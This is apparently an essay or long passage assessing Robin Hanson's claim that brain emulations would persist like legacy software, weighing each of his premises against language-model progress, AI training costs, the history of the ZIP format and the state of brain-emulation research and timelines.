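Hanson's claim that the generality of human brains was "far beyond anything we know how to achieve with artificial code" no longer holds. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human ones on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Forecasting is a good test of generality because questions can be about almost anything. The best AI forecasters are mostly specialised systems, but general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind them. Claude also writes formal proofs about software, a task that has little in common with forecasting elections, and people no longer need a separate hand-built program for each.

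Other parts of Hanson's comparison have held up better. He cited the share of wages that brains earn, and people still earn nearly all wages. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that models still struggle with complex work in the real world. Researchers have tried to measure this by having AI systems run simulated vending machines, organise live events, and manage a real café and shop, including staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The episode lists the gap between clean and messy tasks as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AI. The messy tasks resemble the tangled ones, such as planning and management, that Hanson expected brains to keep.

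How long the gap will last is a separate question, and people who expected AI to improve slowly have a poor record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the past 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Todd's own figures for what would happen if trends continued were also too low.

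### Competence carried over from people

The best reply is that nearly all of this competence came from human brains, through the text that language models learned from. On this view, Hanson was right that a search from scratch would take too many resources, and his only mistake was about the alternative, since engineers found a way to reuse brains' work without running the brains.

That saves part of the fourth premise but does little for ems, because a firm that trains a system on its negotiators' old contracts pays the negotiators nothing more. Hanson does now call AI our descendants, in the Info-Tech interview *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity*, from about ten years after his book. He defines a descendant as something that shares features with you because you caused it to have them, and he counts copying behaviour as a way to pass features on. Language models fit that definition well,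 and if they are what lasts, human competence will have survived without emulation.

New systems might still need a steady supply of human work to learn from. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) reports that when each model in a series is trained on the previous one's output, rare cases disappear first. But *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) reports that the decline stops if developers keep the original human data in the training set. Ems could earn something as teachers in fields that change quickly, but they would hardly earn a large share of world income that way, because one teacher's work can train a system that does thousands of jobs.

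### What training costs

Training a replacement still takes effort, but the effort goes into data, computation and evaluation. Brains need far less data. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, which is roughly 11 trillion words. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the organisers of the BabyLM challenge, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. The models therefore got over 100,000 times as many words. The comparison is a little unfair, because a child also learns from sight and touch, and a trained model can pick up a new task from a few examples. But a brain's efficiency would still be an advantage in jobs with few examples and no good way to practise, and an em would share it.

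Computation for training is expensive, but one training run can serve many jobs. In the earlier example, each kind of job needed its own replacement at an expected cost of $40 million, so ems were safe in any kind of job with fewer than about 57,000 copies. Suppose instead that a firm trains one general system for $10 billion, then spends $1 million on each attempt to adapt it to a particular job, with an even chance of success. At savings worth $700 per copy, the general system pays for itself after replacing about 14 million of a billion copies. Each successful adaptation costs $2 million on average, so it pays in any kind of job with more than about 2,900 copies. If the billion ems are spread evenly across 100,000 kinds of job, each kind has 10,000 copies, which was few enough to protect them all in the earlier example but is now enough to make replacement pay in every job.

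These figures are invented, but the structure is realistic because developers do train general models first and adapt them afterwards. Evaluation is the cost that shrinks least. Where results take years to appear, a replacement is hard both to train and to check. Emulated brains would therefore last longest in jobs with few training examples, slow results and too few workers to justify developing a replacement. Some of these jobs are important, but they are a much smaller group than Hanson had in mind.

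### Legacy in learned systems

Learned systems can become legacy systems too, as a group of Google engineers described in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015). In a learned system, adding one input changes how much weight the system gives to all the others, so "changing anything changes everything". Other teams start using a model's output without telling its owners, and improving the model can then break those teams' programs. The paper estimates that learning code may be only 5% of a mature system, with the rest mostly "glue" that connects it to everything else.

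Networks can also lose the ability to learn. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (2023) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell apart two new kinds of image. A network got 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as well as a simple linear model. This looks a lot like the rigidity that Hanson expects in an em after a few centuries, and it happened without any ageing cells, so it supports his view that learning itself can make a system inflexible. But the researchers largely prevented the loss by continually resetting a small fraction of the network's least-used units. Hanson doubts that rot can be prevented easily, yet this method was fairly easy, at least in small networks.

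People grow attached to old models as well. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they missed the old model's personality, so the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI withdrew the model again about six months later, in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

None of this gives ems much protection. If engineered AI came first, its connections and habits would protect it against ems. If ems came first, engineered AI's tendency to become tangled would matter only if its makers tried to keep one system going for decades, and they don't. Hanson writes of rotting systems in *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* that "in the end we usually just throw them away". AI companies do this every year or so, and they can train the next model with much of the same data. The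 new model also accepts ordinary language, as the old one did, so customers have less to rebuild than they would with a new payroll system.

### Hanson's later views

Hanson has changed his timeline more than his argument. In 2016 he thought engineered AI would need two to four centuries to do almost all jobs, and in 2019 he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was at least a century away. By February 2024, he was discussing a span of 60 to 90 years on *Is AGI Far?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that also compared brains with language models and with legacy software. In the Info-Tech interview, he says another AI boom in about thirty years might produce machines that replace people completely.

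He doesn't think the present boom will do so. He says people have had a burst of excitement about AI roughly every thirty years for over a century. Each time, a new technology did things no machine had done before, and some people concluded that it would soon do everything. He expects current AI to be most useful for software and other work with many well-defined rules. His baseline forecast is that spending on software will triple, with about a fifth of it going to AI companies. He expects this to affect the economy about as much as the internet did, or a bit more, which would only keep the economy doubling every twenty years, as it has for a long time. He accepts some chance that present methods will be much more widely useful, but thinks it unlikely.

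He still sees a "substantial chance" that ems will be the first human-level AI. But he expects a falling population and cultural decline to slow innovation, so he now fears that ems will arrive later than he had hoped.

Most of this responds to the claim that learned systems will soon be good enough, not to the claim that they need no rewrite. If the present boom fades and a later one succeeds, the later machines will presumably learn too, and the difficulty of understanding a brain will make emulations no harder to replace then than now. Past booms are also weaker evidence than they were, since none produced a single system that could forecast elections, prove theorems about software and draft contracts.

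Another of Hanson's remarks in the interview suggests that ems would be vulnerable. Asked whether AI would displace established software companies, he said that a company tied to an old method of production is in trouble, while one with loyal customers can adopt the new method. When cars arrived, people who sold horses suffered, but people who sold transport could switch. An em is a method of production, and the firm that employs it could change methods and keep its customers. Ems could respond by learning to manage engineered AI, as Hanson expects the best software engineers to do, but he doubts that most engineers will be up to it.

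### Which premises survive

Hanson is still right in his first premise, that brains hold the results of an enormous search, but brains are no longer the only source of those results. People have written down much of what they know, and a system can learn much of the rest by watching them work or by practising.

His second and third premises, that brains are integrated and poorly understood, also hold, and they still explain why engineers would struggle to improve an em. That difficulty now counts against ems, because an equally poorly understood rival can improve each time its makers train a new version, while an em can change only modestly.

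The fourth premise fails as Hanson stated it. Researchers found a very different design that does much of a brain's work without a search on evolution's scale. A weaker version of the premise remains for jobs that offer few examples and little useful feedback, where a replacement could stay expensive for a long time.

The objection weakens the fifth premise, that the world already fits human minds, the least. A system that learned from human text also fits human language and, to some extent, human law and business, so ems would share this advantage with it. But ems would still have an advantage in jobs that depend on legal standing, long acquaintance or other people's trust.

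## Whether whole minds, parts of minds or conventions would persist

Hanson's claim that human minds would persist could mean that whole ems keep their jobs, or that engineers reuse parts of emulated brains inside other systems. Perhaps only the conventions that suit human minds, such as languages and laws, would survive. A language model can use human language and work inside a human firm without being a human mind, so the systems that people built around their own minds could last much longer than the minds do.

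### Programs, libraries and formats

The history of one compression program shows how much these outcomes can differ. Phil Katz released PKZIP for MS-DOS in 1989, and hardly anyone runs it now, but its file format, ZIP, is still widely used. Microsoft Word documents and Android apps are ZIP files with different file extensions. In 1995, two programmers published zlib, a library (code that other programmers include in their own programs) that handles the compression method PKZIP had made popular. Browsers and operating systems still include zlib.

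| What survives | Software parallel | Equivalent for minds |
|---|---|---|
| A whole working system | The insurer's 1985 program, still pricing policies | An em that still negotiates contracts |
| A part inside other systems | zlib, inside browsers and operating systems | A copied visual system in a robot that is otherwise engineered |
| A convention | The ZIP format, which outlived PKZIP | Machines that write contracts in English, under laws people made |

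Hanson's template for a bet measures the share of world income that pays for work by emulated minds (ems). He could win if whole ems persisted. It is doubtful whether work by a robot with a copied visual system would count, and contracts in English between two machines would not count.

### The engineer at Microsoft

In *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, Hanson asks what people should hope for if they want the distant future to contain things like today's humans. He compares them to an older engineer at Microsoft in 1990 who wants as much influence as possible on the software of 2016. The engineer should hope that Microsoft stays dominant, because his work fits its frameworks, the shared foundations on which programmers build. If other companies' frameworks take over, programmers will redesign more systems from scratch and discard more of his choices. A young engineer with the same ambition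 should hope that new frameworks win quickly, since she can join them early and shape them. Someone who only wants good software should want frameworks to change at a moderate pace.

Human minds are the old framework in this comparison, and ordinary software is the new one. If ordinary software displaces people first, Hanson expects its engineers to borrow what little they understand about brains. By the time anyone understands brains better, people may have invested too much in other approaches for borrowing to be worthwhile.

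If ems come first, they will be cheaper than human workers, so designers will rely on them more and on ordinary software less. Work, trade and politics will then stay suited to human minds for longer. Ems would also try to break emulations into parts, and Hanson expects them to get further than humans would have. Later software would inherit some of the brain's design elements and standards.

The example is about design choices, though, not careers. The older engineer could have retired in 1995 and still had influence in 2016. So the comparison supports the survival of parts and conventions, but gives little reason to think whole ems would keep their jobs. Ems who learned to take brains apart might even build the systems that replace them.

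This part of the scenario also conflicts with the premise that nobody can divide a brain into useful pieces. Hanson could plausibly say that the premise holds at first and fails later, but then whole ems are safe only until researchers learn how to divide a brain. Ten doublings would give em researchers at least ten centuries of experience to work this out.

A commenter asked what lasting influence horses had on transport that would be missing if people had gone straight from walking to cars. The reply, probably Hanson's, was that people had changed little to accommodate horses because horses' needs were so close to people's. This explains why horses left few traces, but it also suggests that an em era might add few, since an em's needs would be even closer to a person's. That is consistent with Hanson's argument, which only requires ems to give existing human conventions more time to become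 established.

The most common railway gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, comes from wagonways in the north of England where horses pulled coal. This convention persisted, but it did not preserve the horse population. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from roughly 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

### Why conventions are hard to overthrow

In *Entrenchit Happens*, Hanson argues that people often replace small systems but rarely replace a set of interlocking practices that most of the world shares. His examples include the DNA code, the common features of human languages and legal systems, and the way people organise firms. Each has a vast range of alternatives that hardly anyone has explored. He thinks the shared practices last because they are too much trouble to change, and he notes that far more people have tried to overturn such practices than have succeeded.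 Few people expect very different languages or legal systems to dominate soon, so he asks why anyone should expect more radical change in software.

He is probably right about conventions. Someone who adopts a better language alone has nobody to talk to, so everyone has to switch together. But a firm can replace an em without anyone else switching. It can give the job to an engineered AI that writes English, and its customers can carry on as before. When only human minds could use human languages, the difficulty of replacing those languages also protected the minds, but language models have largely removed that protection.

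His question about software also has a partial answer now. Trained networks are very different from hand-written programs, and they displaced those programs in many tasks within about a decade. Yet many of the conventions around software stayed the same. Language models, for example, write code in Python and run on Linux.

Hanson gave mathematics as one example, since nearly everyone uses the same few axioms out of a vast number of possible ones. A commenter objected that mathematicians can often interpret one system of axioms within another, so results carry over and the choice of axioms locks in very little. The commenter argued that concepts and definitions are harder to change because so much earlier work uses them.

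The same distinction should apply to other conventions. The easier it is to convert between two of them, the less the old one is locked in. AI makes it much easier to translate languages and file formats. A firm could therefore work internally in some new format and translate into English only when dealing with outsiders, so English would survive but be used less.

### Ems without the unneeded parts

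Employers might keep emulated minds but change them until few people would call them human. A commenter under the post in which Hanson reported his 2017 polls thought that most jobs would need only some of the traits of a human mind. An em on a help line has to recognise that a caller is angry, but it doesn't have to feel insulted. An em programmer could do without sexual interests or a desire for glory. Removing circuits that a job doesn't use would save processing power, which would give employers a reason to keep removing them. The commenter added that a fairly small change in behaviour can stop people from seeing something as human.

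Another commenter saw no reason why closer integration into larger organisations would remove abilities that firms value today, like speech and higher-level thought. Multicellular life is more complex than single cells, so minds that work together more closely might gain interesting features instead of losing them. This is a good answer to the idea that ems would become simple components, but it doesn't help much with the case of the help-line worker, who could keep every ability and lose only the feelings that interfere with the job.

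Hanson's better defence is his premise that nobody can change a brain more than modestly. If he is right, an employer can't remove concern for status and leave everything else intact. Such drives may also be useful, since a programmer who didn't care about succeeding might not finish the program. The drawback of this defence is that the employer then has to pay for the whole brain.

If engineers could remove the drives cleanly, people would disagree about whether the em had survived, much as researchers disagree about whether a line of code survives being edited. The answer wouldn't matter to an employer, but it would matter a great deal to someone who wanted the future to contain people.

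### What each premise supports

| Premise | Whole ems | Parts of brains | Conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brains hold the results of an enormous search | Supports | Supports | No bearing |
| Nobody can split a brain into useful pieces | Supports | Counts against | No bearing |
| Nobody understands a brain well enough to rebuild or much change it | Supports, until somebody does | Counts against | No bearing |
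| A much better design would take a search of comparable size | Supports | Supports | No bearing |
| Language, firms and law fit human minds | Supports, if rivals fit them less well | Little support | Supports strongly |

Whole ems would persist only if nearly all of the premises hold. If brains can be divided, employers can take just the useful parts, and if a better design is easy to find, they don't need those parts either. Conventions depend only on the last premise, which the success of learned systems has weakened least, and they could persist even if brain emulation never works.

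### Why it matters who arrives first

Old systems are hard to remove in large part because people have built other things around them. An insurer that didn't already run its policies on the 1985 program wouldn't buy it today. The program is tangled and nobody fully understands it, so its current owner is afraid to remove it, and a new customer would be afraid to install it for the same reason. If engineered AI already did most jobs, an em would be like the old program offered to a new customer.

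Hanson can answer that human minds are already the old system. An em would be the same mind on a new machine, like an old program inside an emulator, and it could take over a person's job along with the person's habits and contacts. This answer works as long as people still have the jobs. Ems would therefore have to arrive before engineered AI displaces most human workers, which could happen some years after AI is first able to do their work. Hanson gives much the same condition in *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, where he prefers that ems appear before ordinary software displaces most humans.

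### How close brain emulation is

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. They need to record what neurons do, map how neurons connect, and build a working model from both. The table shows the state of recording and mapping. Some of its neuron counts and recording figures come from Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*.

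| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | All, in about ten individuals | About 50% |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, checking under way | About 80% |
| Adult fruit fly | About 166,000, with nerve cord | All, in both sexes | About 1% |
| Mouse | 70 million | A cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About 1% |
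| Human | 86 billion | A cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Close to none |

Mapping has improved fastest. The cost of tracing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on small animals. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a map of the complete wiring of a male fruit fly, with 125 million connections. The map took a decade of work and is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. Even at one cent per neuron, a human map would cost nearly a billion dollars.

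Recording is harder because it requires a living brain. Schons thinks reliable recording of a whole mouse brain may not come until late this century, if at all. For large brains, modellers will probably have to infer what each neuron does from its structure and chemistry, and nobody has yet shown that this works.

A brain map doesn't guarantee a working animal. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, cleans itself and eats. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that a model of the fly's brain supplies a few signals, such as turn or go forward, and that separately trained software moves the legs. The virtual fly largely lacks learning and internal changes such as hunger.

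Two weeks later, other researchers reported that they had connected a worm's wiring to a virtual fly's body and trained the combination to walk too, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. So a walking fly is poor evidence that anyone has copied a fly's mind. Eon's head of engineering agreed that the company's fly isn't a full copy. The virtual fly is better seen as an early case of a brain-derived part inside an engineered system. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports another case, in which programmers used the new fly map to run the video game Doom.

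The largest attempt to simulate a human brain, made at Fudan University in China in 2024, modelled all 86 billion neurons. It used 14,000 graphics chips and simulated about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of normal speed. Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the researchers had to guess the connections from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell.

Two further gaps matter especially for employment. Most models keep the strength of every connection fixed, so they can't learn. djbinder's *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that such an em might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. An em that could learn, but by slightly wrong rules, might drift from the original person much as someone changes after long use of a drug.

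Schons also expects the first human emulations to be generic, because modellers will have to combine data from many brains. A generic em would have no particular person's memories, so it would lack the professional education that makes an em worth hiring, and it could never acquire one if it couldn't learn. Hanson's argument depends on copies of particular skilled people who keep learning, which would be harder to make than the emulations most forecasts are about.

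### Forecasts with and without advanced AI

Schons thinks a good emulation of a fly or a young fish could arrive in three to eight years with about $100 million of investment. If that works, the first convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and the first human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human emulation a few decades away.

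djbinder puts it in the mid-2040s at the earliest if nobody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, but expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. On those dates engineered AI arrives first, perhaps by decades. Far more money could narrow the gap, but djbinder doubts that emulation will attract anything like AI's hundreds of billions of dollars before AGI exists.

AGI could itself speed up the work on emulation. It would make tracing neurons nearly free, but much of what remained would be slow physical work:

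| Step after AGI | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Finding the rules by which neurons respond and learn | 3–12 months |
| Scanning and testing at least one mouse brain | 2–4 months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months |

The steps mostly have to be done in sequence, so they take 7 to 20 months in total if nothing goes badly wrong. Neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature, regardless of the experimenter's skill. Scanning destroys the brain, so nobody can go back for a measurement that the first scan missed. To scan one human brain in a year, engineers would need about 16,000 specialized microscopes, which nobody yet makes in such numbers.

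Hanson's argument could survive a delay of a year or two between AGI and ems. If firms took ten years to hand most jobs to AGI, ems might arrive while people still held many of them. But an AGI that could find the brain's learning rules in a few months could presumably do most office work too. djbinder estimates that one em would initially cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and thinks ems are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for mental work. For ems to compete, they would have to become enormously cheaper while purpose-built AI barely improved.

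### If engineered AI comes first

Ems would then be newcomers, and an em would have to do a job better or more cheaply than engineered AI to get it. The cost of search would no longer protect ems, because somebody would already have paid it and found a rival. An em could still have an advantage where the customer wants one particular person, such as a company founder whose judgement investors trust, but that market is small.

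Some people might pay to become ems to avoid dying. They could persist for as long as their savings covered the hardware, whether or not anyone wanted to hire them. Whole minds would survive this way, but not for the reasons that keep old software running.

Parts of brains would have poorer prospects than in Hanson's preferred scenario. Engineers who already had a successful design would have little reason to rebuild it around parts of brains. They might still learn from brain data. In November 2026, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* described a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, though questions remain about whether it is feasible or useful. A model that learned to match the recordings without copying the brain's wiring would count as a simulation under the *State of Brain Emulation Report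 2025*'s definitions, and for the legacy argument it would be another learned system.

The main legacy would be living people and the conventions they use. People would still speak their languages, own property and go to court, so any machine that dealt with them would have to handle this. Their conventions could therefore last a long time even if there were no ems. If machines came to deal mostly with each other, the conventions would be protected only in the way the ZIP format is, because changing them would be a nuisance and hardly anyone would gain.
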